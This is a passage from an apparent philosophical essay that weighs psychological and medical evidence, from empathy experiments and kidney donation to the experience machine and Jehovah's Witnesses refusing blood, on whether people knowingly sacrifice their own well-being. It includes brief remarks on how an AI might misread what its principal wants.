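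The researchers varied two things. They told some students that the woman's values and interests were much like their own, which was meant to increase empathy, and told others that she was very different. They also told some students that they would have to keep watching if they didn't help, and told others that they had already seen all they needed to. The share who offered to take the shocks was:

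| | Easy to stop watching | Hard to stop watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Students with little empathy mostly left when they could, as Hobbes's explanation predicts. Students with more empathy offered to help whether or not they could leave. Each group had only 11 women, so the percentages are rough, but In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic had consistent results.

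Perhaps the students who felt empathy helped to avoid guilt, which they would still have felt after leaving the room. To test this, Batson's group ran later experiments that gave people an excuse not to help. In one, participants saw that only two of the seven people asked before them had agreed to help. Those who felt empathy still helped about as often as when five of the seven had agreed. In another, volunteers had to pass a test before they could take the shocks. When the test was so hard that nobody could blame them for failing, people with little empathy did worse than when it was easy, while people with more empathy did better.

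The evidence is less clear than this suggests. Batson's group also tested whether people help to avoid disapproval, in an experiment where some participants believed that nobody else would know if they refused. When other researchers repeated it with 280 undergraduates in a preregistered study, those who felt more empathy did help more. But asking people to take the other person's perspective, which is supposed to produce empathy, had no significant effect on helping, so it is less clear that empathy causes the helping. Critics have also suggested that people feel empathy for those in whom they see something of themselves, in which case helping them might be a way of helping oneself. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, defends Batson against some of his philosophical critics and argues that one of the strongest remaining egoistic explanations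 fails once we define egoism more carefully.

Batson's experiments are mainly about motives. They suggest that some people help for the other person's sake. Even if that is right, a student who offered to take a few shocks in another woman's place may not have expected to be worse off overall than if she had gone home and thought about the woman all afternoon.

Another of his experiments is more relevant to the weak claim. The researchers told participants that they would be able to save someone from shocks without any harm to themselves. Some then learned that, by chance, the shocks had been canceled. If they had wanted to feel good about having helped, this should have disappointed them. But the moods of those who felt empathy improved as much as when they did the helping themselves. They wanted the other person to be spared, whether or not they were responsible for it. If the same is true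 when helping hurts, a person who volunteers to take someone's shocks would be glad to hear that nobody has to take them.

### The price of a shock

Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making*, measured how much money people would give up to prevent pain. They tested 80 pairs of strangers, each with a decider and a receiver. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, a later drug study that used the same task, describes each trial as the decider's choice between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The decider always keeps the money. She gets the shocks in half the trials, and the receiver gets them in the other half.

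The researchers summarized each decider's choices with a number κ between 0 and 1, which measures her aversion to causing harm. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains that the model that fit best had separate values for shocks to oneself and shocks to the other person. In simplified form, the value of choosing the more harmful option is

*V* = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*

where Δ*m* is the extra money and Δ*s* the number of extra shocks. The decider is indifferent when *V* = 0, so her price per shock is κ/(1 − κ). With made-up values of 0.20 for herself and 0.25 for the receiver, she would want at least 0.25 units of money to take a shock and at least 0.33 to give one to a stranger.

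Most people gave up more money to spare a stranger a shock than to spare themselves one, a pattern the researchers called *hyperaltruism*. Reputation probably doesn't fully explain this, because researchers have told people that their choices were anonymous, for example in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*.

However, in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025), the effect largely disappeared when the choice was about losing money rather than gaining it. The paper also cites other experiments that found the opposite bias, with people less willing to hurt themselves for another person's gain than for their own. The original task never asks deciders to take a stranger's shocks, so it shows that people dislike profiting from a stranger's pain but doesn't show that they are willing to suffer in the stranger's place.

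People still cared about their own pain, and caring about a stranger's pain didn't seem to require caring less about their own. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, which repeated the task with imaginary shocks, participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46 percent of trials when the shocks were for someone else and in 37 percent when the shocks were for themselves. In the drug study, the antidepressant citalopram made people more averse to shocks for themselves and for others.

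People can also seem more selfless in hypothetical choices than in real ones. *What we say and what we do* reports an experiment in which people chose between protecting someone else from pain and making money for themselves. They were more willing to let the other person be hurt when the money and the pain were real. This is a reason to be careful with any study of self-sacrifice that only asks people what they would do.

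### Rescuers who didn't stop to think

Nobody in these experiments risked more than a few shocks. The Carnegie Hero Medal is for civilians in the United States and Canada who have risked their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone else. For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (2014), David Rand and Ziv Epstein collected published interviews in which 51 recipients described their decision to help, then asked 312 people to rate how intuitive or deliberate each decision sounded. The raters judged most of the decisions to be highly intuitive, about as intuitive as a set of statements chosen as examples of intuitive decisions. This was also true of the rescues in which there had been time to think.

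Interviews are weak evidence of what someone was thinking in an emergency. Rescuers may be modest or may not remember, and those who died could not be interviewed. Later evidence has also weakened the broader theory that people's first impulse is to cooperate. Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) coordinated a replication in 21 laboratories and found that putting people under time pressure made almost no difference to how much they gave to a common pool.

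If Rand and Epstein are right about the rescuers, the rescues are weaker evidence against the strong claim than they first appear. The strong claim is about what an informed person would choose on reflection, and someone who jumps into a river before thinking about the current has not reflected. A defender of the claim could say that the rescuer would have stayed on the bank if she had. But many rescuers still stand by what they did after having plenty of time to think about it. This strengthens the case against the claim a little, though it is easier to endorse a risk after surviving it.

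In *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, the philosopher Saul Smilansky (2021) considers people who have good lives, want to go on living them, and die or nearly die to save one stranger. Unlike the egoist, he assumes that such a person would, other things being equal, rather not make the sacrifice, and makes it at least partly because she thinks it is right. This is an assumption and not a finding, but it is how most of us understand these cases. If it is correct, the weak claim is true of such a person and the strong claim is false.

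Smilansky also argues that such sacrifices may be a mistake, because the world loses a hero to keep an ordinary person. This argument is about the world's loss, not about whether the hero has misjudged her own interests. A rescuer could accept it and still put her own well-being second.

### Dying for a group

People also die for countries, causes and comrades. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues have studied *identity fusion*, a feeling of being one with a group. Their simplest measure is a series of pictures in which a small circle representing the self increasingly overlaps a large circle representing the group. A person who chooses the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one counts as fused.

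In *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Swann and colleagues (2014) gave people imaginary dilemmas in which they could save five members of their country only by dying themselves. More than 90 percent said that sacrificing oneself was the moral thing to do, but only the strongly fused tended to say that they would do it. The researchers concluded that the fused participants were no less concerned with staying alive than the others, but were more concerned with saving the group. As the weak claim would lead us to expect, they still wished to survive, but their concern for the group outweighed that wish.

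But these were students and internet users reading about a runaway trolley, and saying that you would die for your country carries no risk. *How Identity Fusion Predicts Extreme Pro-Group Orientations* (Varmann et al., 2023) combined many studies and confirmed that people who are more fused with their group report being more willing to do extreme things for it. Most of that evidence is also self-reported.

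Researchers have got closer to studying action by surveying people involved in wars. Whitehouse and colleagues (2014), in *Brothers in Arms*, surveyed 179 members of Libyan revolutionary battalions near the end of the 2011 uprising. Asked which group they felt most fused with, 45 percent of the front-line fighters chose their battalion over their own family, compared with 28 percent of those who had provided logistical support. We can't tell from this whether feeling fused with their battalion led people to fight or developed because they fought.

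*The Devoted Actor's Will to Fight and the Spiritual Dimension of Human Conflict* (Gómez, Scott Atran and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with fighters on the front lines against the Islamic State in Iraq and on online surveys in Spain. The people most willing to make costly sacrifices, including dying, were fused with a group and held values that they refused to trade for anything material. Some of the fighters said they would put those values before their own families. The fighters' answers deserve more weight than the survey respondents' because the fighters had already gone to the front. Still, being willing to die is different from choosing to die, and someone who accepts a high risk of death usually hopes to live.

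I don't think we can reconcile all this with the strong claim by saying that a fighter who feels his group is part of himself is protecting himself when he dies for it. That argument resembles the suggestion that Batson's students helped people in whom they saw something of themselves. The fighter's feeling of oneness with the group may explain why he gives up his life, but his life still ends, and the strong claim is about his own well-being.

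### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Every year some people give a kidney to someone they have never met. Unlike most rescuers, they have months to decide, and doctors examine them, explain the risks and give them repeated chances to withdraw. They also actually make the sacrifice, whereas people who answer trolley problems only say what they would do.

The risk of dying from donating a kidney is small. Massie and colleagues (2024), in *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, counted 36 deaths within 90 days among 164,593 American donors of all kinds between 1993 and 2022. In the last ten of those years, the rate was about 1 in 10,000. But every donor has major surgery that does nothing for her own health, and she spends weeks recovering.

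The psychologist Abigail Marsh has spent years studying how these people differ from others. In *Neural and Cognitive Characteristics of Extraordinary Altruists*, Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 donors and 20 other people. In the donors, the right amygdala, a region involved in processing fear, was larger and responded more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. In *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues (2018) had 25 donors and 27 controls experience pain and watch a stranger experience it. The donors' brain responses to their own pain and the stranger's were more alike than the controls' were. The samples were small, and brain scans can't show what someone wishes, but the results don't support the idea that donors can do this because they are indifferent to pain.

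The largest study of this kind also counts against Hobbes's explanation. *Unselfish Traits and Social Decision-Making Patterns Characterize Six Populations of Real-World Extraordinary Altruists* (Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues, 2023) compared heroic rescuers, aid workers and several kinds of organ and marrow donors with ordinary people. The altruists put unusually high value on what happened to others, including people they were not close to. They also reported less personal distress at other people's emergencies. If they had been helping mainly to relieve their own distress, we would expect them to report more. However, the researchers studied the altruists after they had helped, and giving someone a kidney might change how a person sees herself.

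It is harder to say whether donors end up worse off. They usually say they would donate again, and some describe it as one of the best things they ever did. A donor who expected to feel that way may have thought the operation would be good for her on balance, in which case she is not a counterexample to the strong claim. A donor who expected to lose more than she gained would be one, but the studies don't show how many donors expected that.

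A compensating benefit is harder to find for someone who knowingly dies. In-Mind discusses self-interested explanations even of soldiers who throw themselves on grenades to save their comrades. Perhaps such a soldier couldn't have lived with the guilt of not doing it. But for his death to be better for him, the guilt would have to make the rest of his life worse than no life at all. That might be true of a few people, but the strong claim needs it to be true of everyone who knowingly died for someone else and would have stood by the choice on reflection. I see no reason to believe that, so I think the strong claim is probably false, although no experiment has refuted it directly.

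The weak claim fits the evidence much better. It predicts that a donor will take a less harmful option if the recipient gets the same kidney either way. Until the mid-1990s, surgeons removed the kidney through a long cut in the donor's side. Since then they have increasingly used keyhole surgery, which hurts less and has a shorter recovery. *Increased Rates of Donation with Laparoscopic Donor Nephrectomy* (Schweitzer et al., 2000) reports that more people gave kidneys at one hospital after it introduced keyhole surgery. Most of these donors were giving to relatives or friends rather than strangers, but it seems that the pain and the weeks of recovery had been deterring some people who already wanted to give a kidney.

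## Do people accept harm for the sake of risk, achievement or truth?

A kidney donor accepts harm to help someone else. A mountaineer who risks her life for a summit usually helps nobody, and neither does a widow who insists on learning the painful details of her husband's death. If people accept harm for reasons like these, motives other than concern for others can also compete with the wish for one's own well-being. But the mountaineer and the widow both get something they wanted for themselves, so it is harder to tell whether they end up worse off.

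### Accepting a chance of death

Accepting a chance of harm is different from accepting the harm itself. Suppose a climber's well-being would rise by 20 if she reached a summit, fall by 1,000 if she died, and stay the same if she remained at home. (The numbers are invented.) If the climb carries a 1 percent risk of death and otherwise succeeds, its expected value for her is

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8

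This is better than staying at home, so she climbs. If someone offers her free equipment that halves the risk, the expected value rises to

0.995 × 20 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 14.9

and she takes the equipment.

Her behaviour here is consistent with both the weak claim and the strong claim. She accepts a free reduction in risk, as both predict, and she climbs because the climb's expected value to her is positive. She would be a counterexample to the strong claim only if she climbed while expecting it to leave her worse off. With these values, the climb stops being worth it at a risk of just under 2 percent. At 3 percent its expected value is −10.6, and if she knew that and still went, she would be putting the summit above her own well-being. But nobody can observe these values directly, so a defender of the strong claim might say that if she went, the summit must have been worth more than 20 to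 her. That would make the claim true by definition, as Brandt's theory did.

Using safety equipment sometimes means giving up something else a person wants. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, mentions people who try to climb Everest without bottled oxygen because they want the harder challenge. Such a climber would lose part of what she came for if she accepted oxygen, so her refusal is not evidence against the weak claim.

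### What risk-takers want

BASE jumpers parachute from buildings, antennas, bridges and cliffs. They jump from lower heights than skydivers and carry no reserve parachute. *Comparison of the Personality Traits of Male and Female BASE Jumpers* estimates that about 1 jump in 2,500 is fatal and that 1.7 percent of participants die each year. *BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley* counted 39 deaths in that Swiss valley between 2007 and 2016, out of 50,000 to 200,000 jumps. This implies a death rate of 0.02 to 0.08 percent per jump. *Recreational Skydiving—Really That Dangerous?* gives a rate of 0.0007 percent for American skydivers in 2017.

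Someone who faces a 1.7 percent risk of death every year has about a 16 percent chance of dying within ten years. Most BASE jumpers almost certainly know the sport is dangerous, since more than 70 percent report seeing another participant die or suffer a serious injury. But they may still misjudge their own risk.

Even these rates don't refute the strong claim. If death would be a loss of 1,000 for a jumper, as in the climber's case, then a jump with a 1 in 2,500 risk of death is worth taking if she values it at slightly more than 0.4. A year of jumping would have to be worth a little over 17, which is less than the climber gets from one summit. Someone who has built her life around the sport may value it more than that.

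Researchers who have interviewed people in dangerous sports have generally not found that these people want to get hurt. The sociologist Stephen Lyng, who studied skydivers in the 1980s, called such activities *edgework*. The skydivers wanted to use their skill to stay in control where losing it could kill them, and they disliked dangers they could do nothing about. Eric Brymer and Robert Schweitzer interviewed 15 extreme sports participants, who said they felt fear and treated it as a useful warning. Matthew Barlow, Tim Woodman and Lew Hardy compared skydivers with mountaineers and found that the skydivers were more interested in intense sensations, and the mountaineers in managing their emotions and feeling in charge of their lives.

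These reports come from survivors who may want to defend their sport, but they fit what jumpers do. BASE jumping demands a lot of training and discipline, and jumpers study the site before they leap. Such preparation would make little sense if they didn't care whether they lived.

Volunteers for infection trials resemble both the climber and the kidney donor. In 2021, researchers in the UK deliberately exposed 36 healthy young adults to the coronavirus. Such volunteers accept a small chance of serious illness. They may want to help strangers, but they may also want the payment or enjoy being part of something important. Abigail Marsh and her colleagues surveyed people who had expressed interest in a coronavirus trial. These people seemed more altruistic than a comparison group and seemed to understand the risks. But as with kidney donors, this doesn't show that they expected to end up worse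 off.

### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment helps with mixed motives. He drew it in the same 1977 essay in which he accused desire theories of "definitional egoism". A person acts from *sympathy* when someone else's suffering makes her worse off too, so that relieving it is also good for her. She acts from *commitment* when she chooses something she believes will give her less well-being than another option would. In Sen's example, someone who feels sick when she hears about torture has sympathy, while someone who is no worse off for hearing about it, but thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, has commitment.

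Sen also tells a story about two boys and two apples, one large and one small. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy objects, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first boy has nothing to complain about, because he got the apple he would have chosen.

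This reply works only if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. If he would have taken it because he thought it was right, he has lost something. An AI could make the second boy's mistake by giving its principal the worse of two options because it correctly predicted that she would have chosen it.

People can be committed to a principle or to the truth as well as to another person. Anyone who acts from commitment with full information and after reflection is a counterexample to the strong claim. But Sen's definition doesn't show whether such people exist, and the apple story is invented. To find out, we need to compare what people choose with what they think would be best for them.

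### Choosing against expected happiness

Economists have made a comparison of this kind, using happiness as the measure. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice, close to the consultant's, was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and an otherwise almost identical job that pays $140,000 and allows about 6 hours. The researchers asked people which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

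On average, across all the choices, the two answers matched 83 percent of the time. When they didn't match, the differences usually went in one direction. The students' answers to five of the ten choices they faced show the pattern (the percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness):

| Expected to be happier with | Chose instead | Share of students | Share who did the reverse |
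|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep | More income | 23% | 1% |
| Following their interests | A practical career | 35% | 3% |
| A more social college | A more selective college | 22% | 3% |
| A concert | A birthday | 15% | 7% |
| An apple | An orange | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included the choice between an apple and an orange as a check, because they expected people to pick whichever fruit they would enjoy more. The gaps were larger in decisions that matter more in students' lives. The students also rated how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life, such as health, social status and their family's happiness. Expected happiness predicted their choices better than all of these combined. But when expected happiness was the same, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also made a difference.

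Some people may give up happiness only if they get enough in return. The researchers offered some of the Denver patients a choice between an easier, well-paid career and one that promised lasting fame after death, and repeated the choice at three levels of pay. Among those who responded consistently to the changes in pay, an average of 12 percent chose against their expected happiness at each level, but 22 percent did so at one or more levels. So a person whose choice matches her expected happiness in one case might give up happiness in another.

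Only 7 percent of the students agreed that any such choice they had made was a mistake, although 23 percent thought they would regret it. The researchers also asked many people which option they would *want themselves* to choose, a question about a higher-order wish. In 28 percent of cases, their answer differed from what they thought they would actually choose. When Benjamin and colleagues left those cases out, they still found that other aspects of life influenced choices. According to the UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index*, the team came to doubt that the pursuit of happiness is what really drives people's choices.

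But most of these choices don't look much like commitment. In all seven choices where one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. Some may have wanted it for their families, but others may have given salary too much weight because it is easy to compare. When the Denver patients chose between going to a concert and doing a duty, 12 percent chose the concert even though they expected the duty to make them happier, while 7 percent did the reverse.

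These questions were also hypothetical. *Would you choose to be happy?* (Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos, 2017) describes a later study in which Benjamin's team asked American medical graduates about their real rankings of training programs, which helped determine where they would work. The features that mattered for their rankings again differed considerably from those that mattered for how happy they expected to be. In a study by Marc Fleurbaey and Hannes Schwandt, however, about 90 percent of respondents seemed to be trying to maximize their reported well-being.

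Adler and colleagues also pointed out a problem with asking people to predict their own happiness. Someone who cares a lot about money may expect to be happier with more of it, so her choice will match her prediction even though she didn't choose the money for the sake of happiness. To avoid this, the researchers specified the level of happiness in each option. For example, they asked people to choose between being satisfied with life without enough money to get by, and having enough money without being satisfied. About three-fifths of the nearly 13,000 people they surveyed in the UK and the US chose the life with more satisfaction, happiness or sense of purpose.

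The exception was health. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the earlier survey, 71 to 82 percent of British respondents chose a happier life over a more successful career, depending on how the question described happiness. Only 29 to 43 percent chose it over good health. The new survey of about 4,000 people specified that both lives would be equally long, and respondents split roughly evenly between health and happiness. Half of them first read that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This made people more likely to choose the happy life, but it mattered much less than their own health.

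If hedonism is true, many of the people who chose health over happiness chose the life that was worse for them, but they may have chosen the better one if health is good for people in itself, as many objective-list theories hold. Either way, the result suggests that people want to be healthy partly for reasons other than feeling good.

Respondents also judged which of two lives was better. According to *Adler, Dolan, and Kavetsos (2018) on Choosing to be Happy* (2019), a blog summary of the first survey, slightly more people called the happier life better than said they would choose it. A few may therefore have turned down a life they considered better. But the question didn't specify "better for you", so this is weak evidence against the strong claim.

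### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *experience machine* is a more extreme choice between happiness and something else. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you can connect for life to a machine that gives you any experiences you want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once connected, you won't remember choosing to do so. Other people can connect too, so nobody needs you to stay behind to help them. Nozick asks whether you would connect.

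Most people say they would not connect to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a pleasant life. In a study by Dan Weijers, 84 percent of participants refused Nozick's original version, in which people connect for two years at a time. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71 percent refused a shorter version. If people refuse because they want to live in the real world, they seem to value truth or reality more than pleasure.

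People who refuse the machine may or may not be choosing to be worse off. Nozick's argument is usually directed against hedonism, on the grounds that reality matters to people because contact with it is good for them. If that is right, people who refuse may be choosing the life that is better for them, and so are not counterexamples to the strong claim. A hedonist could insist that life in the machine is better for them. If the hedonist is right, anyone who understands this and still refuses for the sake of reality is a counterexample to the strong claim. The same refusal can't count against both hedonism and the strong claim. Either way, it shows that an AI shouldn't assume its principal wants whatever will feel best.

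However, some people may refuse for irrelevant reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected the terms of the thought experiment, for example because they worried that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, even though Nozick had asked them to set such concerns aside. These refusals are weaker evidence of how much people value reality, because they reflect duties or distrust of machines.

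People may also prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The encyclopedia reports that only 13 percent chose reality, but that figure comes from a version in which their real life was in prison. When he told them nothing about their real lives, they split about evenly. This still suggests that many people who refuse to enter a machine would also refuse to leave one. That preference isn't necessarily a bias, because someone who has spent years in a machine may not want to lose the people and places she knows there, even if they are simulated.

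In another version, Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and 55 percent chose the machine. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive, and the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 percent. The pill is a slightly different test, because people who take it keep their real friends and do real things. But the results suggest that people's attachment to reality depends a good deal on how researchers describe the alternative.

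Some philosophers have tried to avoid these problems by comparing two lives that feel the same, only one of which is real. In a study by Richard Rowland, more than 90 percent of participants said that a stranger should choose the real one. They couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, which may have inflated the figure. Even without that flaw, such a comparison could only show that people prefer reality when they lose no pleasure by choosing it. It couldn't show what they would give up for reality, which is what the strong claim is about.

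### Is achieving a goal part of well-being?

A defender of the strong claim has a good reply to many of these cases. Getting what you have worked for may be good for you in itself, whether or not it makes you happier. Portmore's *Achievement View* holds that achieving a goal can add to a person's welfare beyond anything that the goal's object or the process of pursuing it contributes separately. He distinguishes achievements from windfalls. If someone starts a company to get rich, goes bankrupt and then inherits millions, she has the money she wanted but has not achieved her goal.

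On this view, a climber who suffers for weeks to reach a summit may be better off for it, even if she would have been happier on a beach. A student who chooses a demanding career over a more enjoyable one may also gain more than she loses. Some philosophers think the benefit is greater when the achievement is more difficult, others think it is greater when the achievement is more valuable, and Simon Keller thinks it grows with the amount of productive effort.

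Portmore rejects Keller's version because it would give people a reason to make their goals more laborious for no purpose. If two authors were equally worth reading, it would imply that a reader does better to choose the one whose books require more trips to the library. He thinks how much a person gains from success depends on how much they have given up for it. Suppose two athletes train equally hard for the Olympics. One loves training and is happy to be away from home, while the other hates training and misses his family. The second has more to gain from winning a medal, because if he fails, he will have made his sacrifices for nothing.

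Portmore's *Not-for-Naught View* holds that it is good for a person when her sacrifices turn out to have been worth making by her own standards. He describes a scientist who neglects her family for years to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds it but has a heart attack on her way to publish it. A stranger destroys her records, and she dies without curing anyone. Portmore thinks this is a terrible misfortune for her, because her goal was to cure people and her sacrifices did not achieve it.

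On his view, however, redeeming a sacrifice can make up for what the person lost but can never give her a net gain. Suppose the scientist's life would have been worth 50 in an ordinary job, and her work in the lab lowers that by 10. If the cure reaches patients, redemption can bring her back up to 50 at most. To end up with more than 50, she must benefit in some other way, such as from the difficulty or the value of what she has done. So although his view implies that successful sacrifices harm people less than they seem to, it doesn't imply that nobody makes sacrifices. Like Overvold, he counts an act as a self-sacrifice only if it involves a net loss, which he measures after counting any redemption.

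The Achievement View can explain many cases in which people choose a hard life over a happy one, and probably most cases in which a climber knowingly endures pain. It explains less when success is unlikely. If the scientist's work harms her by 10 units and has a 1 in 10 chance of success, achieving her goal would have to benefit her by more than 100 units for the work to be worthwhile for her in expectation. People do pursue cures and discoveries they are unlikely to achieve, and some would do so even if they thought the odds were too poor to make it worthwhile for themselves.

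It is also less helpful when a person wants something other than an achievement. Suppose the widow only has to open a letter to learn how her husband died. She has no difficult goal, and the truth may make her miserable for years. An objective-list theorist can say that the knowledge is good for her, but it would have to be good enough to outweigh the misery. She might not care whether it is. She may want to know because she thinks she owes it to her husband, which would make her choice one of commitment in Sen's sense.

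A defender of the strong claim could answer that the achievement or knowledge must have been worth what the person gave up for it, but we need evidence of that besides her choice. A climber who says the summit made the whole year worthwhile provides such evidence. A scientist who says that her work ruined her life and that she would do it again gives us reason to think she knowingly put something else above her own well-being.

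## What do ascetics, martyrs and believers who refuse treatment want?

The scientist whose work ruined her life agrees with everyone else about what she lost. Someone who suffers for her religion may not agree. She could see her choice in three different ways:

- She is accepting a real loss for the sake of something greater, such as obedience to God.
- She is losing nothing that matters, because pain or death isn't bad for her.
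- She is giving something up now and will be better off for it in a life to come.

Only the person who accepts a real loss is giving up well-being by her own lights. The others could say sincerely that they would never choose to end up worse off. Someone who watches a person fast can't see which of these she has in mind, but her other choices may give a clue:

| How she sees it | Does she avoid the same harm in the rest of her life? | What would make her stop? |
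|---|---|---|
| It is a real loss | Yes, as much as anyone does | Ceasing to care about the cause |
| It isn't a harm | When it is easy, and she isn't upset if she fails | Coming to think the harm is bad for her |
| She will be repaid | Yes | Ceasing to believe in the reward |

The ancient Stoics thought that pain isn't a harm. They held that only virtue is good for a person, and that health and freedom from pain are "preferred indifferents", things worth choosing that don't make a life go better. So a Stoic with a headache would take a painkiller like anyone else. We would notice a difference only when she refused to do something she thought wrong to avoid pain, or when the pain came anyway and she didn't feel sorry for herself.

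Belief in an afterlife can justify accepting almost any harm in this life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing a treatment raises a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, and that dying now would deprive her of 1,000 units of well-being. Refusing then reduces her expected well-being in this life by 100 units. If she thinks that accepting the treatment might lose her an eternal life worth 1,000,000 units, refusing is better for her as long as she puts the probability of that loss above 1 in 10,000. She can therefore have reason to refuse even if she seriously doubts her religion.

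Some believers reject reward as a motive. Rabia of Basra, an eighth-century Muslim mystic, is said to have asked God to burn her in hell if she worshipped him from fear of hell, and to shut her out of paradise if she worshipped him in hope of paradise. If she meant it, she was willing to accept a loss that nothing would make up for.

### Martyrs who avoided harm when they could

Early Christian accounts of martyrdom describe people who tried to avoid death unless avoiding it meant denying their faith. In the *Martyrdom of Polycarp*, a second-century letter, the elderly bishop Polycarp hides on a farm when the authorities come looking for him. The letter also mentions a man named Quintus who gave himself up, then lost his nerve and offered the sacrifice the governor demanded. It explicitly declines to praise people who volunteer.

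Perpetua, a young mother whom the Romans executed in Carthage in 203, left a diary of her time in prison. The dark and the crowding frightened her, and she was sick with worry about her baby. She was glad when two deacons bribed the guards to let the prisoners spend a few hours in a better part of the prison. Her father begged her to give up her faith for the child's sake, and she refused.

Christians preserved these texts to encourage other believers, so the accounts may be idealized. But the accounts fit the weak claim, because the martyrs accept relief that involves nothing they think wrong. They are poor evidence against the strong claim, partly because Perpetua had visions of heaven and may have expected to be better off there.

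### Refusing blood

Jehovah's Witnesses interpret the biblical command to "abstain from blood" as a ban on transfusions. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal explained that Witnesses believe a person who accepts blood forfeits her chance of resurrection. The patient, Georgette Malette, carried a card refusing blood under any circumstances. The court found no suggestion that she wanted to die, and the card listed several fluids that doctors could give her instead.

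The weak claim predicts this, and Witnesses who need planned surgery behave in the same way. *Transfusion-free kidney transplantation in Jehovah's witnesses* compared 27 Witnesses with 74 similar patients. Doctors treated the Witnesses before the operation to raise their hemoglobin, the substance in blood that carries oxygen. The Witnesses arrived for surgery with 14.2 grams per deciliter, against 11.5 for the other patients. None of the Witnesses had a transfusion around the time of surgery, while about a third of the others did.

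With such preparation, refusing blood may add little risk. *Outcomes from cardiac surgery in Jehovah's witness patients* cites several studies that found no difference in mortality between Witnesses and other heart patients. The danger is much greater for patients who have lost a lot of blood. *Outcomes of cardiac surgery in Jehovah's Witness patients*, a review, reports on 134 Witnesses who had no transfusion and whose hemoglobin fell to 8 g/dL or below (or whose red cell count was similarly low); 50 of them died. *Evans Syndrome in a Jehovah's Witness* cites a study of 300 Witnesses with acute anemia in which mortality rose 2.5-fold for each further 1 g/dL below 8.

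The figures for childbirth are less certain. Green, Abelman and colleagues (2026), in an abstract from *Poster Session 1*, examined 160,516 pregnancies at seven New York hospitals. Women who refused blood products were about 20 times as likely to die as the others, but this estimate is based on one death among the 1,107 women who refused, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 169. The woman who died was one of 373 Jehovah's Witnesses in that group. *Jehovah's Witness patients presenting with ruptured ectopic pregnancies* cites an earlier finding that Witnesses who hemorrhage in childbirth are 44 times as likely to die.

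Malette's refusal seems to have been firm. Her doctor transfused her anyway, probably saving her life, and she sued him a year later. It is less clear what she wanted from the refusal. The court described it as a way of securing her spiritual life. If so, she expected to be better off for refusing. But the only reason given on her card was her resolve to obey a command. If she would have obeyed without any prospect of resurrection, she put obedience above her own well-being and is a counterexample to the strong claim. The judgment doesn't establish whether she would have.

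Other refusals may depend more on the community. Friends and family might shun Witnesses who accepted forbidden blood products, so some patients may have refused partly to avoid losing them. That is a wish not to end up worse off, though a doctor who thought only about survival would miss it.

The Jehovah's Witnesses' Governing Body announced in March 2026 that members could decide for themselves whether to store their own blood for later use, according to AABB's *Jehovah's Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026). In September it extended this choice to red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets from other people but kept the ban on whole blood, according to MyJoyOnline's *Each Jehovah's Witness member now decides whether to accept or donate*.

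This separates two kinds of patient who used to look the same. A Witness who refused red cells only because her religion forbade them can now accept them. One who still refuses must have some other reason, such as her own reading of the Bible. It is too early to know how many there are of each. *Jehovah's Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026), published by AJWRB, a group that campaigns for reform, describes a Witness who needed a transplant and had months to store his own blood. He followed the rule, bled internally after the operation and died. AJWRB acknowledges that nobody can know whether stored blood would have saved him.

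### Pain as part of a bargain

Every year, Tamil Hindu men around the world pierce their bodies with needles, hooks and rods, then carry heavy altars for several hours to a temple of the god Murugan. In *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being*, Xygalatas, Khan and colleagues studied this ritual, the *kavadi*, in a town in Mauritius. They recruited 19 men who planned to take part and 20 from the same community who did not. The men wore armbands that recorded signs of stress and sleep quality for a week at a time before, during and after the festival. They also answered questions about their health and mood before and after the festival.

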